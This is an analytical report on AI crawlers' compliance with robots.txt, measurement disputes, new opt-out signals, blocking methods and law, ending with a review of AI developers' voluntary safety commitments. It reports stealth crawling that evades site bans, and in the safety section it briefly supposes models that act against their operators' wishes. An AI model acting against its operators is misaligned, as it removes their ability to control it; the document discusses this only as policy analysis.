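In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Some Cloudflare customers had barred Perplexity in robots.txt and had also blocked its two declared crawlers, yet Perplexity could still reach their pages. Corral, Singhal and colleagues report in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that Cloudflare tested this by buying new domains that no search engine had indexed, barring all bots in robots.txt and blocking Perplexity's declared crawlers. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the domains,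 Perplexity described their content in detail.

Corral and colleagues reported that blocking Perplexity's declared crawler led to new requests disguised as coming from Chrome on a Mac. The requests came from frequently changing IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Using machine learning and network signals, Corral and colleagues attributed 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day to Perplexity, on top of the 20 to 25 million it declared.

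In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler, ChatGPT-User, read robots.txt and stopped crawling. It stopped again when Cloudflare removed the rule but showed it a block page. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began to block the disguised traffic.

Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots?* (2025) that Cloudflare had mistaken BrowserBase's traffic for Perplexity's. BrowserBase runs web browsers in the cloud for AI agents, and Perplexity said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through the service, for specialised tasks. It also said that its fetches were not crawling, since each one answered a person's question, and that it did not store the pages or train on them. It suggested that Cloudflare might have wanted publicity.

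The dispute over volume is hard to settle. Perplexity's 45,000 requests would be at most 1.5% of what Cloudflare attributed to it, and Cloudflare described its fingerprinting too vaguely for outsiders to check. But Perplexity did not explain how its answers came to describe new domains that had barred it in robots.txt and also blocked its crawlers. It may have reached them through BrowserBase, which it used occasionally. Perplexity's argument that it was fetching pages to answer users' questions might excuse ignoring robots.txt, but it does not explain why a program acting openly for a person would pose as Chrome after a site had turned it away.

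Both companies had something to gain. Cloudflare sells bot blocking and assured customers in its post that its products already stopped the traffic. Perplexity needs other people's pages to answer questions and had been a Cloudflare customer.

### TollBit's 30% and Known Agents' 98.5%

TollBit measures the share of AI bots' requests that go to pages robots.txt bars them from, on the publishers' sites it monitors. In TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025), this share rises from 3.3% in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. For the fourth quarter of 2025, Digiday gives TollBit's figure as 30% overall and 42% for ChatGPT-User. Press reports have also given 13% for that quarter, but that is almost certainly the second-quarter figure with the wrong date.

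That share can grow without any bot behaving worse. If a bot ignores every robots.txt file, its bypass share is the share of its requests that fall on forbidden pages, so it rises when more site owners write bans. The mix of bots also changed. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, training crawls fell by about 15% and requests by bots that fetch pages to answer questions rose by about 33%. OpenAI withdrew its promise about ChatGPT-User on 9 December, three weeks before the quarter ended, so the withdrawal can explain only a little of the increase in the bypass share.

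Page fetchers are bots that load pages in answer to a question. PPC Land, using TollBit's data, reports that about 15% of identified page fetchers reached forbidden pages on European sites in the first half of 2026. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot, the crawler of the search company You.com, each did so on nearly half of the European sites that barred them by name. Because the 15% covers only Europe and only page fetchers, it does not show that bypassing has halved since late 2025.

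Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* reports a compliance rate of 98.5% across more than 5,000 websites that use the company's analytics. The rate covers all bots, and only 28% of bot traffic on those sites is related to AI. If the rate counts every bot visit, AI bots broke the rules on at most about 5.4% of their visits (1.5 ÷ 28), even if they committed every violation. Including other bots therefore explains only a small part of the gap between Known Agents' and TollBit's figures.

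The choice of websites probably matters more. In the second quarter of 2025, 52.5% of the American sites in TollBit's network barred GPTBot. In Zyte's 2026 survey of popular sites, only 12.7% barred any AI crawler by name. A bot that ignores all rules will therefore seem much less compliant on TollBit's sites than on an ordinary mix of sites.

Each firm's figure also helps sell its products. TollBit offers publishers a paywall for bots and a way to license their pages. Both look more necessary when bots ignore robots.txt. Known Agents sells automatically updated robots.txt files, which are worth buying only if bots obey them. Either firm could get a convenient number without inventing data, through its choice of sites and denominator.

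### One bot, three scores

Suppose a bot requests 10,000 pages in a month, and 100 of the sites it visits have banned it. It obeys the ban at 50 of them and takes three pages from each of the other 50, which makes 150 forbidden pages. It also fetches robots.txt once at each of the 100 sites.

| What the researcher measures | Calculation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Page requests that the rules allowed | 9,850 ÷ 10,000 | 98.5% |
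| Banning sites where the bot stayed out | 50 ÷ 100 | 50% |
| Requests to banning sites that were for robots.txt, as at Duke | 100 ÷ 250 | 40% |

All three scores are correct. The first is suited to judging how much of a bot's activity breaks rules. The second is closer to what a site owner wants to know before writing a ban. The third falls as a disobedient bot takes more pages, so a few disobedient bots that take many pages can pull down the average for a whole type of bot.

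If another 100 sites ban the bot and it treats them the same way while still making 10,000 page requests, it takes 300 forbidden pages. Its bypass share by request doubles from 1.5% to 3%, but its compliance by site is still 50%.

### One request in 667

*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a count by ScalePost, an AI visibility company. Over 30 days, crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about 1 billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt. This figure often seems to show that AI companies hardly look at the rules.

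That share amounts to about 1.5 million fetches of the file, or one for every 667 requests. Averaged over 50 properties, four companies and 30 days, it is about 250 fetches per company per property per day. RFC 9309 normally allows a crawler to reuse its copy of the file for 24 hours, so one fetch a day is enough. The average is far more than the standard requires, even if each property has several web addresses and each company several bots.

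An obedient crawler can also have a low share of requests for robots.txt on a site that welcomes it. If it reads the file once a day and then fetches 100,000 permitted pages, robots.txt accounts for 0.001% of its requests. At Duke, all of ChatGPT-User's requests under the full ban were for robots.txt, because it was allowed to fetch nothing else. The 0.15% share therefore doesn't show whether crawlers obeyed. One bot's frequent checks could hide another that never checks, and the count leaves out whether the other requests were for forbidden pages.

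### Borrowed names and missing names

An impostor may call itself Googlebot because so many sites let that crawler in. Site owners then see Googlebot on pages their robots.txt disallows and blame Google.

Kim and colleagues looked for impostors by checking which network each bot's requests came from. When more than 90% came from one network, they treated requests from the others as suspicious. They flagged 18 bots, but most had few suspicious requests. Googlebot had 33 out of 9,103, and the Chinese search engine Baidu's crawler had 381 out of 15,132. The method also flags genuine requests. One of the networks flagged for the marketing firm Ahrefs' crawler is named after Ahrefs, and one of those flagged for Bing's is named after Microsoft. However, Duke filtered out many impostors before they reached the logs, so an ordinary site probably sees more of them.

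A small amount of impersonation can greatly lower a bot's measured compliance. In the worked example, impostors making 1.5% of the requests under the bot's name could have taken all 150 forbidden pages, and the violations at 50 sites would have been wrongly attributed to the real bot. Researchers can reduce this risk by comparing visitors' IP addresses with those the companies publish, as Liu and colleagues did where they could.

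Bots without a recognisable name distort the results in the opposite direction. If the bot in the example had sent its 150 forbidden requests through a scraping company that poses as Chrome, it would have scored 100% by request and by site. At Duke, bots that gave a known name accounted for only 42% of recorded visits. The rest came from people and unnamed bots, in unknown proportions. TollBit (2026) lists scraping services whose software does not obey robots.txt by default, but studies that sort visitors by user agent usually miss the pages these services take.

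A tester can catch such a bot by giving it an address that nobody else knows. Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?*, an undated test, gave each of 12 AI assistants the addresses of two secret pages on one site and barred one of the pages in robots.txt. Each page contained its own reference number, so an assistant that repeated the number must have read the page. Nine of the assistants fetched the barred page, while ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not.

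Of those nine, only Mistral's fetcher gave its documented name. Gemini's fetcher used the name "Google", which was not on Google's public list when TollBit counted about 45 million requests under it in 2025. Microsoft's Copilot got the page through the scraping company Diffbot, which posed as a Chrome browser. A single question to Grok, xAI's assistant, led to visits from 17 addresses in countries including France, Mexico and Brazil, all identified as coming from Mac browsers.

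The testers tried each assistant only once and pasted in the exact address, a situation in which an assistant acts most like a browser. The results may not hold for other sites or later versions. Cloudflare saw disguised requests after it had blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, whereas these testers used only robots.txt, so Perplexity's good result here does not refute Cloudflare's report. The method cannot measure undeclared training crawlers, because testers have no way to direct them to a secret page.

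### Which crawlers comply

Training crawlers that large American AI companies openly identify as their own have the best record. GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed full bans at Duke and on Liu and colleagues' sites, where Meta's and Common Crawl's crawlers did too. This is partly because a company that names its crawler is easy to catch cheating, since anyone with a spare domain can repeat the test. Bytespider, the clear exception among named training crawlers, broke the rules in both university tests and again in TollBit's data for 2026.

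Named search crawlers also mostly obey full bans. PerplexityBot may be an exception, since its compliance rate at Duke was 90% when robots.txt left one directory open but only 20% under the full ban.

Whether user-triggered fetchers obey robots.txt depends on the company that runs them, and can change with that company's policy. Claude-User obeyed it in the one test that included it, as Anthropic promises. Add-on apps, headless browsers and hired scrapers mostly ignore the file, and those that pose as people are unlikely to be traced to the AI company that wanted the page.

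Every experiment with a known date in which ChatGPT-User obeyed robots.txt took place before December 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its promise that the bot would comply. The main figures since then come from TollBit.

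## New signals, blocks and laws in place of goodwill

OpenAI could withdraw its promise about ChatGPT-User by editing a web page, because only that promise bound it to the rule. Engineers at the IETF and the AI companies have since worked on a clearer signal for companies to honour. Site owners have started using blocks that work without the crawler's cooperation, and some legislators have given machine-readable requests legal force.

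### A rule that names a purpose

A robots.txt rule applies to a named crawler, whatever that crawler does, so a site owner who wants to appear in search results but stay out of AI training data has to learn the name and purpose of every company's bots. About two years ago the IETF started a working group called AI Preferences to let sites state which uses they accept, whoever is using the content. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) traces the effort partly to the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise to respect such statements.

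The group has split the work into two drafts. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define the categories of use. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, describe how to attach a preference to a page. An owner can add a line to robots.txt:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

Every crawler may fetch the whole site, but the owner asks that nobody train AI on it. Adding the line "Content-Usage: /ai-ok/ train-ai=y" would make an exception for one directory. The server can also send the preference with each page. The crawler applies the rules that were in the file when it fetched the page, so a restriction added today does not cover copies that companies already hold.

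On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a different method. His draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, needs only two lines:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The first line names a purpose instead of a crawler. With these lines, a site owner asks every participating company not to train generative AI on any page of the site. The owner can add "Allow: /press-kit/" to exempt one directory, and the longest matching rule applies, as in RFC 9309. Existing software can already read such a group, which is an advantage over the working group's method because Google's software discards lines with labels it does not recognise, as Sasson (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*.

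A group with an asterisk never matches Kelley's new name, so a site that bars all robots has stated no preference about training. Neither has any site whose file predates the proposal. According to Abu-Fadel, Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for publishers, objects that this treats training as permitted until an owner opts out. Kelley's draft itself records no preference in these cases, but a developer that finds none will presumably train, so Springer is right about the effect.

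The proposal covers only training. It has no category for search or for grounding (fetching pages to support an AI system's answer). A crawler that respects the two lines can still request every page, so they don't help hosts such as SourceHut that complain about load.

### Four promises and one refusal to promise

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the day Kelley submitted the draft. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Kelley told the working group's mailing list Anthropic had begun to implement it.

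| Company | When it will honour the two lines | What a site refuses by using them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | work has begun, no date given | training |
| OpenAI | "in the coming months" | training |
| Microsoft | from 1 February 2027 | training, with a separate control for grounding |
| Google | early 2027 | training, plus grounding in Gemini |
| Meta | no commitment | not applicable |

The same two lines will have a wider effect at Google than elsewhere. Google will treat a site that uses them as if it had also barred Google-Extended, a name that sites already use to keep their pages out of Gemini. That name covers both training and grounding, and a site can't refuse one without the other, so a publisher that wants Gemini to cite its articles must also let Google train on them. Google has a separate opt-out for the AI features in its search engine.

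Microsoft lets site owners choose, page by page, to refuse training but accept grounding. They can also allow grounding in Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, while refusing it in the service Microsoft sells to other companies. Microsoft is retiring two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, that sites have used until now to keep their pages away from its AI. According to *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026), a temporary control for sites that use the old tags opens on 15 December 2026 and expires on 30 September 2027, and owners have until 1 March 2027 to set new preferences.

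The change could hurt owners who switch cautiously. According to Sasson, once Microsoft finds a new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores all the old tags there. If an owner with 1,000 tagged pages converts ten to try the new system, the other 990 lose their protection.

OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the signal a "voluntary effort" and says the company's existing crawler controls will stay in force. OpenAI hasn't explained which rule it will follow if the two conflict, for example if a site allows GPTBot but refuses training.

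Meta has not committed to the proposal. Its spokesman Andy Stone wrote that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences, but that does not commit Meta to following them. Sasson's site also reported that new commercial terms, which took effect the day the other companies made their announcements, let Meta crawl and train on the website of any business that uses its products.

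### What the critics say is missing

Cooper regrets that the proposal has no line for search. After long argument, the working group had provisionally agreed on a definition of "search". Google and Microsoft, which together hold nearly the whole search market, could have offered sites a simple way to accept search and refuse training. She also objects that the industry's attention has moved from training to how models use pages to answer questions. The working group is still arguing over how to define that use.

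Refusing to let companies train on a page also does not stop search engines from reselling its indexed content. News Media Alliance's *Wholesaling of Search Indexes* (2025) complains that Google, Microsoft and Brave make their search indexes available to AI companies. Microsoft's new control addresses part of this complaint, but only for its own index.

Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online publishers, called the proposal "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying pages from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl. This is probably the most serious objection, since developers can already use both to get around a site's rules. Bannister still thought the signal worth using as one more tool.

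Springer also objected that four large companies had backed a draft before the IETF had reviewed it. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF. The working group had planned to send its own two drafts for publication in August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*, but it was still revising the vocabulary in September. Cooper expects that Kelley's lines may become the standard in practice if enough sites adopt them, whatever the IETF decides. Browser makers settled the lifetime of certificates in much the same way, but Apple could enforce its limit by rejecting certificates that broke it, and publishers have no such power over models.

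Some participants see a competition problem, and the issue came up on the group's mailing list. On 25 November its chairs ruled that the group was no place for "debating market structure" and said they would treat sustained antitrust arguments as disruptive. In *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*, Nottingham (2026) directs anyone with such a concern to the IETF's lawyers. In *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, digitalmedusa complains that debates about training data centre on publishers and neglect the people who use the internet and AI services.

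### A request that nobody can check

In *aipref update*, Martin Thomson of Mozilla, who edits both of the working group's drafts, acknowledges their main weakness, which is that site owners have "no obvious way of checking" whether a company follows their preferences. When a crawler ignores a ban in robots.txt, the forbidden request appears in the site's logs. But a preference about use applies after the crawler has fetched the page, and the request looks the same whether or not the company later trains on it. The group's charter rules out work on technical enforcement and on auditing AI training.

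The chance of detection, q, in the cheating condition is therefore close to zero. Cheating could still be detected through a leak by an employee, documents that a court orders a company to hand over, or a model that repeats an article word for word. Developers already try to prevent such repetition for other reasons.

Thomson thinks the damage to an AI company's reputation from ignoring robots.txt is enough to make it comply, and that competitors would resent a firm that gave sites a reason to start blocking. This fits the record of the large companies' named training crawlers, but it fits hired scrapers poorly because nobody knows which company to blame. He also expects that sites would soon block the internet addresses of even a malicious crawler, but the crawlers that overwhelmed SourceHut spread their requests across too many addresses for that to work.

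### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Web users once had a signal much like Kelley's. From 2011, browsers could add the line "DNT: 1" to every request. This asked websites and their advertising partners not to track the user from site to site, but companies that ignored it faced no consequences.

The advertising industry promised in February 2012 to honour Do Not Track. A few months later Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default setting did not express the user's choice. Roy Fielding, an editor of the Do Not Track standard, wrote a change to the Apache web server that made it ignore the signal from Microsoft's browser. Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014 and Twitter in 2017. The World Wide Web Consortium, which was developing the standard, closed its working group in January 2019 because too few companies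 had adopted the standard. A California law of 2013 required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but it allowed them to ignore it.

If hosting platforms add Kelley's two lines to millions of files without asking the owners, AI companies could one day raise the advertisers' objection and argue that the lines don't show what the owners want.

Global Privacy Control, which a group of researchers, browser makers and publishers launched in 2020, is technically almost the same. The browser adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request. But California's privacy regulations require covered businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell or share the user's data. In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million after the state's attorney general found that its website ignored the signal, among other failings. In 2025 the retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million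 to California's privacy agency in a case that also involved ignored signals. Under a state law signed that October, browsers must offer such a setting from January 2027.

Besides having legal force, Global Privacy Control is easier to check than a preference signal for AI training. An investigator can switch it on, open a shop's website and watch whether the browser still sends data to advertisers. Training happens inside a company, where outsiders can't observe it. If a fine is 1,000 times what a company gains by cheating but the chance of discovery is one in 2,000, the expected fine is half the gain, so cheating is still profitable. A binding preference signal for AI training would therefore also need some form of inspection.

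### Turning crawlers away

A block keeps a crawler from getting the page, so it does not depend on the operator's honesty about how the page will be used. Cloudflare has offered its customers a single switch for blocking AI bots since July 2024. In July 2025 it began asking the owner of each new domain whether to admit AI crawlers, blocking them by default. It also began a trial that lets sites charge AI crawlers for access. The server answers a crawler's request with code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. If the operator accepts, the crawler repeats the request with its agreement to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site.

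Cloudflare can recognise crawlers that a single site would miss. An address that fetches one page from each of 100,000 websites looks like a person to each site, but Cloudflare may see thousands of those requests. Mail blocklists pool evidence in a similar way, but anyone could run one, whereas Cloudflare's method requires carrying a large share of the web's traffic.

### Signed requests

Blocking works better if honest bots can prove who they are. A method called Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group is developing, adds signatures to web requests:

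1. The operator creates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. The bot signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, so nobody can copy it and use it elsewhere or much later.
3. The request also tells the site where to find the public key.
4. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the key and checks the signature.

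OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which operates a browser for its user, has signed its requests in this way since 2025. Signatures prevent simple impersonation, since a scraper that calls itself Googlebot can't sign as Google. They also remove most doubt about who broke a rule. But they prove only identity, and a scraper that benefits from passing for a person has no reason to sign. A site can't refuse every unsigned request, because ordinary browsers don't sign theirs.

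Signing could also create new gatekeepers. Anyone can publish a key, so a site still has to decide which keys belong to operators it trusts, and most sites will leave that decision to someone else. Whoever keeps the list of trusted keys will hold a position like that of browser makers, who maintain root stores.

### Puzzles for browsers

Smaller hosts have used proof of work, which makes each visitor's computer do a calculation before the server sends the page. The best-known program is Anubis, which the developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025 after an AI crawler overloaded Iaso's code server. GNOME used Anubis for the puzzle that only 3% of requests passed.

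The server sends a random string. The browser has to find a number to add to the string so that the hash function SHA-256 gives a result starting with, say, four zeros. Each character of the result has 16 possible values, so one attempt in 16⁴, or 65,536, succeeds on average. The browser can find the number only by guessing, while the server checks it with a single calculation. The visitor then receives a cookie and does not have to solve another puzzle for some time.

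A laptop that tries 500,000 numbers a second solves the puzzle in about an eighth of a second. The work is small for a scraper too. If it throws away its cookies and solves a new puzzle for each of a million pages, it needs about 65.5 billion attempts. At 10 million attempts a second, one processor core on a server finishes in under two hours.

Puzzles therefore stop crawlers mainly because many crawlers cannot run the program that solves the puzzle, and this protection lasts only until their developers adapt. In August 2025 Codeberg, a non-profit that hosts open-source code, reported that AI crawlers had learned to solve Anubis's puzzles. Harder puzzles would help a little, but they would burden people with old phones long before they hindered a company with a data centre. Visitors who have switched off JavaScript cannot get through.

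### What blocking costs the people who block

The Rutgers and Wharton study estimates that publishers lose 7% of their weekly traffic by blocking crawlers. An earlier version found a 23% loss for large publishers, but a fall of about 14% when it counted only visits by people. Part of the 23% was therefore presumably bot traffic, which publishers may have been glad to lose. The study relied on robots.txt rules, so it covers publishers that asked crawlers to stay away. Publishers that block them at the network level might lose more. Some publishers may also have started blocking because their traffic was already falling, which would exaggerate the effect.

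Even a small loss makes it hard for publishers to act together. When one newspaper blocks an AI assistant, the assistant can answer from a competitor's report of the same event and send its few visitors there, unless the competitors block it too. Each publisher is better off if the others do the blocking, so Katsur asked them all to block at the same time.

Blocks also harm bystanders such as the Internet Archive, much as MAPS's listing of Media3 harmed Peacefire. Some local news outlets limit the Archive's access, and The Guardian had its articles, but not its home pages, removed from parts of the Archive's service. The Guardian acted as a precaution and had not documented any AI company taking its articles from the Archive. A reader who wants to check in ten years what a newspaper first published may find no independent copy.

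### Cloudflare as gatekeeper

Cloudflare decides which bots count as verified, and most of its customers probably keep its defaults. In its dispute with Perplexity, it gathered the evidence, judged it and imposed the penalty, partly by a method outsiders could not check. Google's decision against Entrust at least rested on a public record. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells protection against bots and handles payments from crawlers.

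Cloudflare's power over crawlers is limited because its customers can overrule its blocks. A site owner who wants Perplexity's visitors can let its bots in, whereas a website cannot make Chrome accept a certificate from a certificate authority that Google has removed. Crawlers have less protection, since a new search engine or university project that Cloudflare does not recognise has to persuade the company or approach each site separately.

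In September 2025 Cloudflare also added its own signal, "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no", to the robots.txt files it manages for more than 3.8 million domains. The signal allows search but not AI training, the combination that Cooper wanted from Google and Microsoft. But Cloudflare can't make Google obey it, and its customers can't realistically block Google's crawler, because Google sends them most of their visitors. Regulators have more influence over Google, and in January 2026 Britain's competition authority proposed requiring it to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features.

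### American courts

In the United States, ignoring robots.txt does not by itself break the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag, CNET and IGN, sued OpenAI in April 2025, claiming among other things that its crawlers had broken the act by fetching pages that Ziff Davis's robots.txt files disallowed. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed this claim in December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which does not control access to the lawn. In 2001, eBay's lawyer had used nearly the same comparison to argue that robots.txt did have legal force.

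The ruling is consistent with RFC 9309, which states that its rules do not authorise access. It comes from one trial court, so other judges need not follow it. It also did not decide Ziff Davis's main complaint, that OpenAI copied its articles without permission.

Trespass, the basis of eBay's victory over Bidder's Edge, has become harder to prove. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that unwanted electronic messages are not trespass unless they damage a computer system or impair how it works. eBay had shown little actual harm, so hosts such as the Wikimedia Foundation and SourceHut, which have recorded how much crawlers cost them, might have a better case.

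Websites that don't own what they publish can also find it harder to stop scrapers in court. In 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed the social network X's claims against the scraping company Bright Data, partly because they would have given X a kind of private copyright over posts that belonged to its users.

A site that uses technical barriers has a stronger argument under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, because a scraper has to get around them. Reddit's lawsuit against Perplexity and three scraping companies relies on this theory, as does Google's December 2025 suit against SerpApi, one of the three. Both suits concern the protections on Google's search results. If courts accept the theory, barriers will protect sites legally as well as technically, while a site that relies only on robots.txt will have neither protection.

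Whether training needs permission is a separate question of fair use, the American doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. Federal trial judges reached different conclusions on that question in 2025. OpenAI made its view clear by publishing a post called "Fair use benefits everyone" on the day it announced its support for Kelley's signal.

### European law

European Union law gives the opt-out legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the copyright holder has expressly reserved that use. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Research organisations and cultural institutions that mine works for scientific research have a separate exception that copyright holders cannot opt out of.

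Courts have had trouble deciding what counts as a reservation. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against the publisher DPG Media in a case about the news-monitoring company HowardsHome. DPG's robots.txt files barred several AI bots by name, including GPTBot, but the court held that this did not reserve DPG's rights against HowardsHome, which the files did not name. Kelley's lines would avoid this problem for AI training because they specify a purpose rather than particular bots.

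In Hamburg the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had published a large collection of image links for training AI. The agency that displayed his picture had terms of use, written in ordinary English, that banned automated programs. The trial court suggested in 2024 that the ban might count as machine-readable, because software can now understand such text. In December 2025 the appeal court disagreed, at least for the technology available in 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture. LAION won in both courts. An owner who relies on a standard signal does not have to argue about what software could understand in a given year.

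The EU's AI Act builds on the directive by requiring developers who sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations, wherever they train the models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Under the Commission's template, a large developer lists the top 10% of domains it scraped, by amount of content taken. Site owners can check the list for their own domains, which gives them a little of the inspection that the IETF group left out. But the summary does not show which pages the developer took or what the site's robots.txt contained at the time, and small sites will seldom be listed.

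The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can meet the act's requirement. Signatories agree to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt under RFC 9309, not to get around technical barriers such as paywalls, to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and to give copyright holders a contact for complaints. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

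The IETF's decisions therefore matter more in Europe than Cooper's remark about standards in practice might suggest. The Code extends the promise to later versions of the robots.txt standard that the IETF shows to be workable, and the draft by Illyes and Thomson would formally update the current version, RFC 9309. If the IETF approves the draft, signatories could hardly treat its preferences as optional. Kelley's lines could also qualify, because the Code covers machine-readable signals that copyright holders have widely adopted.

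OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. The act itself still requires both companies to respect reservations if they offer their models in Europe.

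## The informal safety norms of AI developers and their record

The EU's Code of Practice covers safety as well as copyright, and most of its safety chapter began as promises that AI developers made before any law required them. The promises concern models that could do serious harm, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or acting against the wishes of the people who operate them.

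### Six norms and their origins

| Norm | Origin | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 7 companies in July 2023, 16 by July 2024 | whatever each company chooses to publish |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies in May 2024 | whether a company has published a safety framework |
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic, September 2023 | the text and each revision of it |
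| A safety report with each model | OpenAI's report on GPT-4, March 2023 | whether the report came out, and when |
| Outside testing before release | GPT-4 again | whatever the testers may publish |
| Sharing information about risks | Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | almost nothing |

The White House commitments covered eight areas. Companies agreed, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, to publish what their models can and cannot do, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The text set no penalties, and nobody had the job of checking progress.

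At a summit in Seoul, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia went further by each promising to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework had to identify the risks the company would consider intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test each new model for and what it will do if a model has one. For example, if a model could substantially help someone with basic training in biology to make a known weapon, the developer might have to block requests for such help and guard the weights more closely before release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May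 2024. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

Developers call the report that accompanies a model a system card or model card. OpenAI says outside testing also goes back to GPT-4, when it let independent groups test early versions before release. One of them was METR, a non-profit that measures dangerous abilities in AI models and takes no payment from developers for this work.

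Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They keep these exchanges confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how well they honour the agreement.

### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest in discussion.

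The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the highest scores: OpenAI 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. The average was 53.3%, and Apple had the lowest score, 13.3%.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. If so, it is hard to tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything, because the study did not compare the signers with companies that made no commitments.

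A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, and the companies had promised to report publicly under just one of the eight commitments. This matters most for the worst result, on protecting model weights, because a company with excellent security may have good reason to say little about it. Some disclosure is evidently safe, though, since Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three indicators from published documents. The average score for protecting weights is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section. The higher figure cannot be right, because eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and none met all three indicators. Even if the other five had each met two, the average would have been 20.8%.

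Other scores are too generous. The average for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92.2%, largely because half the companies made no models that generate them and passed automatically. All 16 got credit for belonging to an information-sharing forum, since all had joined a consortium run by the American government. Seven showed that they belonged to a forum that actually shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

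### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, has graded developers since 2024. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The highest possible score is 4.3. The earlier scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

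| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
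| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Only Meta's score improved. DeepSeek's and xAI's scores fell the most, while the top three companies' scores barely changed. OpenAI's overall grade dropped from C+ to C, though its score fell by only 0.03. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to keep control of systems far more capable than today's.

The index also shows two clear breaches of the Seoul commitments. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. In July 2026 the reviewers were still advising both to publish one.

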